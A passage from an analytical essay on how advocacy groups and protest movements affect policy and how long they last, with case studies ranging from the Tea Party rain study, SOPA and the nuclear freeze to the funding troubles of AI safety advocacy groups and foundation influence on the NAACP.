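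Their evidence on organizational form has other gaps. Citizen groups made up about 26 percent of the interest groups that people named as major players, although they were only about 14 percent of registered lobbying organizations and spent far less than business did. But "citizen group" covers both the Institute and the League. The membership figures count names on a list, so they don't distinguish an active chapter from a mailing list that nobody reads. Members also cannot rally around issues they have never heard of, and more than 70 percent of the issues got no television news coverage.

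The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tries to reconcile these findings with Gilens's by suggesting that a few entrenched groups at the top shape policy, while the spending of all the others cancels out. But when Baumgartner and colleagues tested a similar idea, they found that the number of groups on each side from *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies did not predict success. That list was also Gilens and Page's main source of interest groups.

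A simpler reading is that interest groups have a modest effect, which is visible across 1,779 cases but hard to see in 98. Both studies found that policy depends mostly on other factors. Gilens and Page's full model, which included elites and interest groups, explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes.

### What rain revealed about the Tea Party

A county with many angry conservatives will probably have both a large Tea Party rally and a large Republican vote, even if the rally has no effect. To measure a rally's effect, a researcher needs something that changes the size of the crowd but has no other connection with politics. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues used rainfall for this purpose in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013).

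On April 15, 2009, the deadline for filing federal income taxes, activists held Tea Party rallies across the United States, and it rained on some of them. In an invented example, two sets of counties have the same politics and the same usual April weather, but it rains in only one set that day. An average of 800 people turn out in the dry counties and 400 in the wet ones. At the next election, Republicans get 1,000 more votes in the average dry county. Since the weather was a matter of luck, the extra 400 protesters are the most likely explanation for the extra 1,000 votes, or 2.5 votes per protester. The reasoning is the same with real data, and economists call the rain an instrumental variable.

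The weather predicted attendance. Places with good weather also had a stronger movement afterwards, as measured by donations, media coverage and social network activity, according to a 2011 draft by Madestam and colleagues. Those places then cast more Republican votes in the 2010 midterm elections, with each additional protester adding well over one vote. An earlier version, quoted by The American Prospect, put the number at 7 to 14, but the abstract of the published article does not include that range.

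Madestam and colleagues found that members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts. This is stronger evidence than the Belgian experiments provide, because the politicians in those experiments only said how they would respond to an imaginary protest.

The researchers also argue that the rallies changed people's political views rather than just showing politicians what voters already thought. The number of extra votes fits that explanation, since each protester can cast only one.

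Because chance determined where it rained, this study comes closer to proving cause and effect than the other two. But it measures the effect of a somewhat larger crowd in one place than in another, so it cannot show what would have happened without the Tea Party. The extra people in dry places were also those whom rain would have kept at home, and more committed protesters may have a different effect. Finally, a legislator's more conservative voting record does not necessarily change the law. Less than a year after the rallies, Congress passed the health reform that Tea Party protesters opposed.

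The study provides even less evidence about who should organize a rally. The Tea Party had both hundreds of local groups and wealthy backers, and comparing rallies by rainfall can't separate their effects. However, the later rise in donations and local activity suggests that the rallies worked partly by building support that lasted beyond the day. Skocpol would predict roughly this, although nobody has used the weather to compare rallies that left local groups behind with rallies that did not.

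### Genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States

National averages can hide the unusual results of individual campaigns, including some over technology. Campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops made similar arguments in the United States and Europe but got very different results. American farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in 1996, and by 2000 more than half of US soybeans were GM. The European Union approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004. In 2015 it allowed national governments to ban their cultivation, and more than half of them did. The campaigners' victory in Europe was still incomplete, because European farmers continue to feed their animals imported GM soy.

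Organization clearly played a part. In *Fighting for the Future of Food*, Schurman and Munro describe how a small network of activists working across continents changed the public's view of GM foods and closed markets to them. But a better or older movement does not explain why Europe was different. In *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (2006), they trace the movement back about thirty years and find that it started in the United States, where activists had less success than in Europe despite their head start.

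Food scares are the most popular explanation for European opposition to GM food. In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow" disease. The first large shipments of GM soybeans reached Europe that autumn. The timing probably mattered, especially in Britain. Yet Austria was one of the most hostile countries well before it found its first case of BSE in 2001. It banned a type of GM corn in early 1997, and that spring more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering. Fear of BSE could have spread to Austria from abroad, but the country turned against GM food without having found any cases of its own.

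Retailers were an easier target for European campaigners than governments were. In Britain, a few supermarket chains sold most of the groceries, many of them under the chains' own names. A chain that dropped GM ingredients gave up very little, because shoppers saw no benefit from them, and its rivals then had to explain why they still used them. The frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998, and the biggest supermarkets followed within about a year, so food companies could drop the ingredients without waiting for a law.

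The same kind of pressure worked in the United States when a buyer could apply it. Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, stopped selling its GM potatoes in 2001 after McDonald's and other large customers turned them down. In 2004 it shelved its GM wheat, which many American farmers feared they could not sell to Europe and Japan. Neither decision required Congress to act. These cases are good evidence that retailers and other buyers matter, because the country, its laws and its activists were the same as in the fights that campaigners lost.

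Institutions mattered at least as much. In Europe, each new GM crop needed approval, and a group of national governments could hold it up. Opponents were therefore defending the status quo and could press their case in several capitals. In the United States, the government had decided to regulate GM crops mostly under existing laws, and in 1992 the Food and Drug Administration said it would treat most GM foods like other foods. American campaigners had to get a new rule adopted, which Baumgartner and colleagues found is harder than defending the status quo.

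The industry also fought back. The Nation's *Food Fight Comes to America* describes a public relations campaign against the activists and "product disparagement" laws that let food producers sue their critics. In the first such case, Texas cattlemen sued the television host Oprah Winfrey over a program about mad cow disease. She won, but a small group without her money might have stayed silent.

Retailers and institutions explain the difference between the continents better than how campaigners organized. Organization still mattered, because campaigners had to frighten the supermarkets and lobby the governments, but it is hard to credit either staff-led advocacy or mass membership alone. Greenpeace, which led many of the protests, was run by professional staff with donations from supporters who did not set its policy, while the Austrian petition needed more than a million people to sign in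 person. The two continents also differ in so many ways that nobody can say with much confidence how the European campaign would have gone without BSE.

### How the internet stopped two copyright bills

In January 2012, millions of people helped stop two bills in Congress without joining an organization. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), in the House, and the Protect IP Act (PIPA), in the Senate, would have let the government seek court orders telling internet providers to block foreign websites that offered pirated films and music, and telling search engines to stop linking to them. The film and music industries, the US Chamber of Commerce and several unions supported the bills. PIPA had passed its Senate committee with no votes against it.

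Small staffed groups did much of the early work against the bills. Lawyers and technologists at organizations such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology explained how blocking could damage internet security and lawful speech. Fight for the Future, which a handful of people had founded months earlier, organized a day of protest by websites in November 2011. Technology companies also lobbied, and they had the attention of nearly everyone who used the internet, which no advocacy group could buy.

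On January 18, the English-language Wikipedia blacked out its pages for a day, after about 1,800 of its volunteer editors had discussed what to do. Google covered its logo with a black bar and linked to a petition that collected more than 7 million signatures. Wikipedia's blackout page let American readers look up their representatives, and more than 8 million did. A count of members of Congress by the news organization ProPublica went from 80 supporters and 31 opponents at the start of the day to 65 supporters and 101 opponents a day later. On January 20, leaders in both chambers postponed the bills, and neither ever came to a vote.

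The blackout was only one reason support in Congress fell. The sponsors had already begun to retreat on website blocking, and on January 14 the White House had said it would not support a bill that reduced freedom of expression or put the internet's security at risk. But few members of Congress had any reason other than the protest to announce a change of mind on January 18. The protest was not astroturf, since the companies put their names on it.

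This kind of coalition is very well suited to blocking a bill. Its members only had to agree to oppose the bill and do one thing on one day, and their reasons could differ. Google worried about its costs and legal risks, Wikipedia's editors about censorship, and many readers probably just about losing websites they liked. They were also defending the status quo. The coalition didn't have to hold a convention or bring the crowd back the following month.

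The next campaign suggested that the coalition depended heavily on the companies. In April 2012 the House passed the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, which would have made it easier for companies to share data about online threats with the government. Privacy groups called for more protests. This time, companies such as Facebook supported the bill, which protected them from lawsuits, and no website with tens of millions of daily users shut down in protest. The Senate did not pass the bill, but Congress enacted a similar law in 2015. The companies' change of sides is one possible explanation for the difference. Another is that the public cared less about this issue.

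Writing a rule is a different task from stopping one. Some of SOPA's opponents in Congress had an alternative, the OPEN Act, which would have sent complaints about foreign piracy sites to a trade commission and cut off the sites' income without blocking them. Google and other companies backed it, but it never got a vote. Seven million people had signed a petition against SOPA and its companion bill, but legislators could not tell from it which remedy the signers would accept, or whether they wanted one at all. The signers also had no one to bargain for them, whereas the League's president at least knew what her delegates had voted for.

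Net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, is the best counterexample. In 2014 many of the same groups and websites urged the public to write to the Federal Communications Commission, which received nearly 4 million comments, and in 2015 the commission adopted strong rules. A crowd of this kind can therefore help get a rule written, but the commission's own lawyers drafted this one, President Obama had publicly asked for strong rules, and advocates with legal staff had spent years preparing the argument.

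Defending the rule was harder. A commission with a new majority repealed it in 2017, despite millions more comments and another day of online protest. The commission restored it in 2024 under the next administration, and a federal appeals court struck it down in January 2025. Advocates could not win that last round with mass comments, because judges do not decide cases by the volume of public support.

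A blocked bill can come back. In January 2025, Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, one of SOPA's leading opponents in 2012, introduced a narrower bill that would let copyright owners ask courts to order the blocking of foreign piracy sites. She had negotiated it with the film and technology industries. The millions who had signed petitions against SOPA in 2012 had no organization to tell them about the new bill or ask whether they still opposed the idea.

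## Which form lasts longer

A campaign can leave behind an organization, a public ready to act again, or a rule, and it often leaves one without the others. The crowd that stopped SOPA broke up within days, but Congress never revived the bill. The abortion rights groups that Staggenborg studied outlived *Roe v. Wade*. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which ended American and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere, has lasted decades longer than the protest movement that preceded it. A lasting rule can still disappoint the people who wanted it. Meyer points out in *How to Save the World* that the number of nuclear tests rose after the treaty, as governments continued testing underground.

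The crowds, organization and policy effects of the American nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s each lasted for a different length of time, so the campaign is a good case for distinguishing among them.

### From town meetings to Congress

In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a short proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, provided each could verify that the other had stopped. That November, voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts backed the idea by about three to two, according to *Calling to Halt*, a book chapter on the campaign. Activists from around the country met in Washington the following March and agreed to build local support before they tried to change national policy.

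Local votes gave people an easy way to take part. In March 1982, 159 Vermont towns passed freeze resolutions at their annual meetings. In Cornwall, voters took up the resolution between items on a new furnace for the firehouse and land for a parking lot. On June 12, between 750,000 and a million people marched to Central Park in New York, then the largest protest rally in American history. That fall, about 18 million people voted on the freeze in referenda around the country, and 60 percent supported it.

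The campaign was never purely a volunteer effort. In California a millionaire businessman, Harold Willens, paid for media consultants and direct mail. He also persuaded organizers to drop a passage about spending the savings on social programs, which polls suggested could lose the measure nearly 10 percent of the vote. The measure passed by 52 percent to 48, so Willens may well have saved it. But organizers worried that support won this way was "a mile wide and an inch deep."

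Politicians took up the freeze sooner than the campaign had planned. Cortright (2024), in *Peace Movements and Policy*, recounts that the campaign's original strategy paper had warned against entering national politics too early. But once members of Congress began introducing their own resolutions in 1982, activists felt they could not let politicians speak for them. Over 15 months of amendments, the House resolution grew from 16 lines to 152. It passed in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but by then it was nonbinding and full of conditions. Leon Panetta, then a California congressman, told his colleagues that "you can interpret anything you want in this resolution." The Senate rejected the freeze, and within weeks of the House vote both chambers agreed to fund the MX, a new missile that could carry ten nuclear warheads.

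### How quickly the crowds went home

The Freeze Campaign was already declining. In March 1983 President Reagan had offered a rival answer to the fear of nuclear war, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles, which critics nicknamed "Star Wars." He also began to talk more about peace. In 1984 all the leading Democratic candidates for president endorsed the freeze, and the nominee, Walter Mondale, lost by a landslide. In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, an older national peace group, and the combined organization later took the name Peace Action. The campaign had held its largest march about two years after its first local votes, and the merger ended its separate existence about five years after that march.

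Meyer argues convincingly that people leave such movements when officials seem to be dealing with the problem, which makes huge protests look less urgent, rather than simply because they get tired. Reagan had this effect without accepting a freeze, by sounding less frightening and promising to negotiate. A movement for an AI treaty could lose its crowds in the same way as soon as governments announce talks, long before they sign anything.

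*Calling to Halt* adds that the Freeze had no militant wing, which made it easier for politicians to borrow its language without making real concessions. This claim is harder to judge. The British movement did include militants, and it kept growing for longer, with membership of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament rising from 9,000 in 1980 to more than 100,000 in 1985. But American cruise missiles were also due to arrive in Britain during those years, so British campaigners had less reason to think the danger was passing.

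The longest-lasting protest of the period was small. In September 1981, 36 women marched from Cardiff to Greenham Common, an air base in southern England where the missiles were to be kept, and some of them camped there. The protest lasted nineteen years, despite repeated attempts to evict the women, and continued after the missiles had gone. It shows that a group can survive for years without professional managers if its members are committed enough, although very few people will make that kind of commitment.

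Cortright, himself a peace campaigner, disputes the idea that the American movement collapsed. He distinguishes the Freeze Campaign, a single organization, from the broader movement, which turned to lobbying. SANE and several similar groups reached their peak membership around 1986, four years after the New York march. Lobbyists from these groups met every Monday in Washington to coordinate. They could quickly get hundreds or even thousands of registered voters to contact a particular member of Congress.

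This is probably the best evidence for combining the two forms. The volunteers of 1982 had brought in many people willing to act, and staff found work for some of them after the marches ended. It is weaker evidence for groups without members, because the lobbyists' influence depended on the voters they could call on.

### What the Freeze won, and how long it lasted

The United States never adopted a freeze, but scholars disagree about whether the campaign changed policy in other ways. Cortright's main argument is that Reagan softened his language and promised to negotiate before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in Moscow in 1985, so a friendlier Soviet leader cannot explain the change. Meyer largely agrees, and argues that the return to arms control gave Gorbachev room to carry out his reforms. *Calling to Halt* is more reserved. It credits the campaign with making the administration tone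 down its ambitions, but stresses that the campaign failed to stop the testing, production or deployment of weapons.

The best reason for caution comes from Cortright's own account, in which negotiations remained largely deadlocked until Gorbachev arrived. The timing is therefore good evidence that the movement changed Reagan's public statements, but weaker evidence that it affected the agreements he signed. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to eliminate their countries' intermediate-range missiles, including those European protesters had marched against. Reagan had proposed this bargain in 1981, when few people expected the Soviets to accept it. European protests may have encouraged him to make the offer, but the treaty also required a Soviet leader willing to accept it.

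The campaign against the MX missile has a clearer result. The original plan was for 200, and by 1985 Congress had cut the number to 50. Activists lost many of the votes but won often enough to keep shrinking the program. Peace groups cannot claim all the credit, because they had unusual allies in the Mormon Church, ranchers and Native American communities, who opposed the plan to move the missiles around a huge area of Utah and Nevada.

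These gains lasted much longer than the Freeze Campaign. The Air Force never deployed more than 50 MX missiles, and it retired the last of them in 2005. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles survived until the United States withdrew in 2019. Neither the MX limit nor the treaty needed a mass movement to defend it every year, because both had become existing policy, which Baumgartner and colleagues found hard to change.

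Rules can also gain defenders inside government. Meyer cites the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, set up in 1961, whose officials kept thinking about arms control when the public had stopped. This protection has limits too, since the State Department absorbed the agency at the end of the 1990s. Rules that a new administration can rewrite by itself are less secure, as supporters of net neutrality and, later, some supporters of AI rules discovered.

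### Which groups survive a downturn

The Freeze is a single case, and surveys give a better idea of which kinds of organization usually survive. *American Peace Movement Organizations* (Colwell and Bond 1994) describes a survey that began in 1988, when interest in peace campaigns was already falling. The researchers took groups from a national directory and divided them into larger and smaller ones at a budget of about $30,000 a year. More than 400 groups replied. In 1992, after the Cold War had ended, the researchers wrote to the same groups again and heard from almost 250. About four in ten did not answer the second time, although some of those still existed.

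Between the two surveys, the median membership fell from 1,500 to 1,000 among the larger groups and from 63 to 45 among the smaller ones. The smaller groups' median annual spending also fell, from $6,250 to $2,800, but the larger groups' rose faster than inflation, from $85,000 to $110,700. The poorest of the larger groups may have closed or stopped replying, which would raise the median even if no group's budget grew. Or some groups may have made up for lost members with larger donations. In either case, an organization's income can hold up while its membership shrinks.

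The sociologists Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo used these surveys to study which groups had died. They expected paid staff to help groups survive. Kim (2012), in *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality in the North Carolina Environmental Movement, 2003-2009*, reports that they instead found that, among small local groups, moderately professionalized ones were more likely to die than those run entirely by volunteers. Groups with a formal structure, meaning clear lines of authority and responsibility, were more likely to survive.

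These two results are more compatible than they may seem, because a group can write bylaws and choose a treasurer without paying anybody. Once it hires someone, it has to find a salary every month, and a small group in a shrinking movement may not manage that. A volunteer group with the same drop in income can cancel its newsletter and carry on.

In a thesis that Edwards supervised, Kim studied a similar question in a movement that was not collapsing. The study began with a random sample of 400 groups from a list of 738 environmental groups in North Carolina. After removing groups that had closed or did not belong on the list, researchers interviewed representatives of 187 in 2003. Kim had enough data to analyze 177 of these groups. When Kim checked on them in January 2010, 35, or 20 percent, were no longer active.

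Kim found no clear difference in survival between groups with paid staff and groups run entirely by volunteers after accounting for differences such as the staffed groups' larger memberships, greater funds and more formal structure. Before that adjustment, 14 percent of the staffed groups had died over the seven years, compared with 28 percent of the volunteer groups. (One of Kim's tables labels this result as though staff had raised the risk, but the death rates show that the label is reversed.)

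Kim concludes that staff made no significant difference to survival, which may be too strong. If a group hires a fundraiser who doubles its budget, and that keeps it alive, comparing only groups with equal budgets misses the fundraiser's effect. The thesis does show that paying staff does not guarantee survival. Kim also cites two earlier studies, one of poor people's organizations and one of women's and racial and ethnic organizations, that found no significant link between paid staff and survival.

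The number of individual members was a better predictor of survival. In the model that combined the main explanations, groups with more individual members were clearly more likely to survive, as were groups that worked through local and state institutions. Groups that went to court were less likely to survive. Older groups and those with more formal structure also survived more often, but neither pattern remained clear in the combined model.

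| | Peace groups, 1988–1992 | North Carolina environmental groups, 2003–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of the movement | Shrinking after the Cold War | No comparable collapse |
| Paid staff | Moderately professionalized small local groups died more often than volunteer ones | Staffed groups died half as often, but the gap was no longer clear after adjustment |
| Formal structure | Linked to survival | Linked to survival, but not clearly after adjustment |

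Both studies therefore suggest that being organized helps a group more reliably than having professional staff. They disagree about the raw effect of staff, perhaps because paying staff is riskiest for a group when its whole movement is losing support.

Kim also analyzed volunteer and staffed groups separately. Among volunteer groups, the older ones and those with more members tended to survive. Among staffed groups, those with bigger budgets and those with mostly middle-income members did better. Kim suggests that middle-income members provide steadier income through dues and gifts. These results would fit the idea that each form depends on different resources. But Kim estimated the effects of 11 or 12 traits at once from only about 21 deaths among the volunteer groups and 14 among the staffed ones, so the individual results are fragile.

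Staffed groups that belonged to a larger organization had about 12 times the odds of dying, but the standard error was larger than the estimate. The estimate for volunteer groups was higher, at nearly 20 times the odds, but it was also too imprecise to interpret. Kim took the lack of a significant effect among volunteer groups to mean that affiliation did them no harm, but the data cannot settle whether belonging to a federation helps or hurts a local group. A federation can also survive the loss of many chapters, so the death of a chapter is a poor guide to how long the federation will last.

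### When the money or the volunteers run out

A staff-led group can fail suddenly because all its money may come from a few funders. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strong laws against catastrophic risks from AI, closed in 2025 after about two years because it could not raise enough money. Its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides, and in three cases congressional offices had accepted its changes to draft bills. It had also written a model law that would have created a licensing system with independent audits for AI developers.

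The group's own mistakes probably contributed. It hired too quickly, which left some people in unsuitable jobs and the organization short of technical expertise, and two members of the founding team left early. Its defenders also blame funders for holding advocacy to a higher standard than research. Funders have a reason to do so, because a clumsy advocate can turn a political party against the whole cause, while a weak research paper mostly wastes money. Other donors were also harder to find because American tax law prevents many foundations from giving to a lobbying group of this kind.

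Some of the Center's work could survive its closure, since its staff compiled internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor. Its relationships were harder to pass on, because an aide who had come to trust the Center's staff would have to build that trust again with someone else.

Membership groups usually decline more slowly than staff-led ones. Fewer people come to meetings, nobody volunteers to be treasurer, and the group may exist on paper for some time after it has stopped doing anything. Money is supposed to be less of a problem for them because many small payments are unlikely to stop all at once, but that is true only if the members' payments fund the organization.

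About 200 people apply to volunteer with PauseAI every month, yet in mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes warned that its money would run out in October. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 while building groups in more than 15 countries. They said it needed at least $300,000 a year to keep its executive team and continue operating, and they wanted enough funding that it was "never again one grant away from closing."

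Dues could in principle cover that. If members paid $50 a year, as in the invented League, and the chapters kept none of it, PauseAI would need 6,000 paying members. Its French chapter, the first to support itself, had a little over 100. Most of PauseAI's supporters give it time or attention rather than money for salaries.

PauseAI's British chapter also depended on the global organization for money. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the global organization could fund the chapter only until the end of June 2026, and the chapter had secured nothing after that. Even some of the volunteering relied on donors. PauseAI appealed for €21,000 to give at least ten volunteers €175 a month during 2026, so that they could do more than a few hours' work on weekends.

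The protests continued into November. Boero (2026) reported in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* that the French group had called a march for November 14 from the American embassy to the Chinese one to demand an international treaty. A week later, hundreds of people marched in London at the British group's invitation, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. That suggests a turnout broadly similar to the 300 who marched there in February.

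PauseAI's volunteers could still bring out a crowd for the London march after funding was due to run out, but this leaves open whether the global organization had found a new patron or was still paying its staff. If that organization did close, the French chapter would probably have the best chance of continuing, because it has its own staff and at least some paying members.

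## Who can claim to speak for the public

A group can last for decades without a good claim to speak for anyone. In the invented fight over hiring software, the Institute's research director represented nobody, but the committee had reason to listen to her because she understood the software. The committee also had reason to listen to the League's president, because she answered to her members.

### Members, experts and the public interest

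Advocates usually say they should be heard because their members authorized them, because they have expertise, or because they are right about what is good for the public, but each of these reasons supports a weaker claim than they would like.

Authorization is the easiest to check, but it covers only the people who gave it. The League's 40,000 members are fewer than one in 6,000 American adults, so its president can speak for the League but not for job applicants in general. Critics often attack groups on this point. *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making* (Rasmussen and Reher, 2022) mentions a complaint in The Guardian that a British parliamentary committee had taken evidence on road safety from a group whose membership was "tiny" as a proportion of drivers.

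Expertise supports claims about what a rule would do. An analyst who has tested hiring software can tell a committee that an audit will miss bias against small groups, and this is worth hearing even if nobody elected her. But she cannot determine from her tests how much bias people should accept in return for cheaper hiring.

Campaigners against the slave trade were right about the public interest in 1787, whatever the British public thought at the time. But nearly all advocates believe they are right, and it can take decades to find out whether they are. It is easier to check whether a group wants what most people want. Rasmussen and Reher cite research that found public interest groups sided with the majority more often than companies and business associations did. But agreeing with the public does not give a group the right to speak for it.

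### People who cannot join anything

Some people cannot authorize an advocate. Children cannot vote, foreigners have no say in the American rules that shape the software they use, and people who will be born in 2100 do not exist yet. If officials listened only to groups with members, they would hear plenty from doctors and broadcasters but nothing on behalf of these people, even when a rule affected them more. Members can also make things worse for outsiders, as when a union's current workers accept a deal that gives up future workers' pensions. An unelected advocate may misjudge what children need, but that is probably better than nobody considering them, so membership is the wrong test for a group like the Children's Defense Fund.

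This is a strong argument, but future generations cannot dismiss or even contradict an advocate who speaks for them. Rasmussen and Reher borrow the term "self-appointed representatives" for interest groups in general, and it fits her especially well because she is free to decide what future generations want. One advocate can say that they would want governments to halt advanced AI because it might kill everyone, and another that they would want it sooner because it might cure diseases.

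The objection is most damaging when an advocate could have asked people and chose not to. In 1918 the Black scholar and editor W. E. B. Du Bois complained that the trustees of white philanthropies found it "much easier to work for the Negro than with him", though Black Southerners had plenty to say about their own schools. Similarly, a Washington Post critic objected in 2021 to a Senate hearing on whether college athletes could earn money from their names, because the witnesses mostly favored the athletic association and the athletes had been left out.

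So the case for an advocate without members is strongest when she speaks for future generations and weaker when she speaks for teenagers or foreigners, whom she can consult. It also supports arguing on a group's behalf more than bargaining for it. A committee can check her reasons for saying that a clause would protect children, but if she accepts a weaker clause on the children's behalf, she makes a concession that wasn't hers to make. The Institute's director did much the same when he agreed to the exemption for small sellers.

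### Did foundations tame the civil rights movement?

The Institute's director can be dismissed, and the foundations that fund his work can stop paying. Patrons may therefore change what advocates ask for.

Patrons can affect advocacy in several ways that look alike from outside. Suppose a foundation that worries about biased software gives the League $500,000. If the League was already campaigning for audits, the foundation has selected a group that agreed with it. If the League keeps its goal but replaces its chapter organizers with lawyers, the money has channeled it into a different way of working. If the members' main concern was low pay, and the League drops its pay campaign to get a grant for audits, the foundation has captured it.

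The sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert looked for these effects in *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), which combined newspaper records of civil rights protests with data on funding. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, summarizes their results. Protest grew before outside money arrived, which counts against McCarthy and Zald's idea that such money helped start the movement. Foundations favored moderate organizations, especially after the mid-1960s, and cut back after 1973, when disruption had already declined. Jenkins and Eckert concluded that the money channeled organizations toward moderation. But some funders knowingly supported militants, apparently to help them, and the money did not seem to distract the movement from its more militant "Black power" agenda.

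In a later study of social movement philanthropy from 1953 to 1990, quoted in *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*, Jenkins and Halcli called foundation support "overwhelmingly reactive" to protest. One exception came in 1953, before the best-known protests, when two foundations began paying for voter education at the Highlander Center, a training school in Tennessee that later advised Martin Luther King's organization.

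The finding that foundations favored moderates is better evidence of selection than of channeling. If the money goes to groups that were already moderate, the movement's moderate wing grows without any group becoming more moderate. To show channeling, a researcher has to follow the same groups over time and find that they changed their methods after receiving the money.

Tax law can also channel movements toward particular tactics, even if no funder intends it. The law professor David Pozen has proposed that changes since 1969 push foundations toward litigation by giving it clearer tax benefits. Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, doubts that this has had much effect. A movement that needs both lawsuits and protests will spread the savings across both, just as a baker who gets cheaper flour but still needs butter will make more pie crust with the same recipe. Witt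 allows that tax breaks may matter more when a movement is already arguing about how to balance the two tactics, because they help one side of the argument.

### A funder and the NAACP

Francis (2019) argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* that a patron did capture the NAACP, the country's leading civil rights organization, a generation before the period Jenkins and Eckert studied. In its early years, it concentrated on lynching and mob violence. It got an anti-lynching bill through the House of Representatives, though not the Senate. In 1923 it won *Moore v. Dempsey*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that a mob-dominated trial was unfair. Yet the NAACP is now best known for its campaign against segregated schools, which led to *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954.

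Francis attributes much of this change to the Garland Fund, which Charles Garland, a reluctant heir, had endowed with about a million dollars. Garland told the Fund's directors not to control the groups they supported. Its first grants to the NAACP, in 1922 and 1923, paid for publicity against lynching. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the only Black member of the Fund's board, advised the Fund to keep supporting that work. His report listed five recommendations, with lynching first and fair school funding last.

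Other directors preferred labor and education. In May 1929 the board stopped taking applications and decided to choose its own projects. That October a committee proposed spending about $300,000 on a campaign for equal rights in schools, voting, railroads and juries. The smallest item in the proposed budget was $10,000 for work on lynching. In 1930 the board approved a $100,000 version that focused on schools and had no program on racial violence. Then the Depression shrank the Fund's assets. By 1934 the NAACP had $10,000 to work with, and its lawyer, Charles Houston, decided to spend it all on education.

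Francis relies mainly on board minutes and letters. She read the minutes of about 320 NAACP board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and counted mentions of racial violence, education, labor and voting. Racial violence was the most mentioned topic every year until 1931, after which mentions of education rose sharply. The letters behind the 1930 plan show that Morris Ernst, a director of the Fund, pressed the NAACP's Walter White for a proposal. White eventually sent one "drafted along the lines which you suggested," adding that he had "no pride of authorship."

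The letters are good evidence that Ernst shaped the plan, but weaker evidence that White opposed it. In the passages Francis quotes, White complains about vague instructions but never argues against school cases. Francis reads his slow replies as quiet resistance, though he may simply have resented sending the same cost estimates twice. The minutes are also ambiguous, because a board that had just won a grant for school cases would naturally spend more time on schools. Recorded lynchings had also fallen steeply during the 1920s, which could have made the issue seem less urgent.

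Witt, who has written a history of the Fund, once suggested that the NAACP had co-opted its patron. He now prefers "mutual remaking," because the Fund brought Black organizations and labor unions together and each learned from the other. He also notes that the Fund's committees almost completely controlled grants in their areas, and that insiders increasingly sponsored the winning projects. Johnson sat on the committee that proposed the NAACP grant, so the NAACP was hardly an ordinary applicant. The board approved the grant by only 6 votes to 5, with Communists and their allies preferring to fund groups that promoted Black self-determination in the South. But Johnson's seat did not give the NAACP control of the grant, since the joint committee that oversaw it had three members from the Fund and two from the NAACP.

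The evidence supports a narrower claim than Francis makes. The Fund probably redirected the NAACP's program of lawsuits, but it did not take over the whole organization. Francis acknowledges that the NAACP kept lobbying Congress against lynching. The best test would be to compare the NAACP with a similar organization that turned the money down, but there is no obvious candidate.

The NAACP raised most of its money from its members, but this did not make it independent of funders. Before the Garland Fund, it had received nothing from foundations and no gifts of $1,000 or more. Its legal defense fund held only $1,068 in 1924, so a patron offering $100,000 had great influence over which cases it could bring. Francis expects funders to have the most power over groups that are new or short of money. That may explain why her findings differ from those of Jenkins and Eckert, who studied foundations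 responding to a movement that was already strong.

The NAACP is one of several suspected cases of capture by funders. Francis cites Robert Allen's argument that the Ford Foundation moved the Congress of Racial Equality from Black power toward Black capitalism. In the Niskanen Center's *How philanthropy diverts social movements*, the researcher Erica Kohl-Arenas reports that dependence on foundations limited what the California farm worker movement could do. To show that wealthy donors have captured AI safety groups, a critic would likewise need records of what those groups wanted before they received the money, because a list of grants doesn't show whether donors changed the groups' goals or chose groups that already shared theirs.

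### What citizens think of the groups officials consult

Rasmussen and Reher tested whether citizens care which groups officials consult. In 2019 they surveyed 9,357 people in Britain, Germany and the United States. Each person read two invented accounts of a decision by the national legislature, one on tax cuts for makers of hybrid cars and the other on limits on sugar in drinks. The researchers randomly varied which groups the legislature invited to a hearing: equal numbers of business groups and cause groups (environmental or consumer organizations), more of one kind than the other, or neither kind. They also randomly varied whether the policy passed, which groups got what they wanted, and what most of the public thought.

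Participants then said how far they agreed that the process was fair, that it was democratic and that policymakers had considered all the relevant views. The researchers averaged the answers into a score on a five-point scale.

| Who was at the hearing | Change in score compared with equal numbers |
|---|---|
| More cause groups than business groups | −0.33 |
| More business groups than cause groups | −0.49 |
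| Neither | −0.95 |

The standard errors were only about 0.02. Leaving out both kinds of group lowered scores more than defying public opinion did. A decision that 70 percent of the public supported scored 0.43 points higher than one that 70 percent opposed. Leaving out both groups also had a larger effect than people's own views. Those who strongly agreed with the decision scored the process about 0.65 points higher than those who strongly disagreed. The statement about considering all the relevant views nearly describes who was invited, which could have inflated the result, but analyzing the three statements separately produced similar estimates.

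When business groups dominated, participants gave the process a lower score than when representation was balanced, even if the decision went the cause groups' way. They scored it lower still if business groups also got what they wanted at the cause groups' expense.

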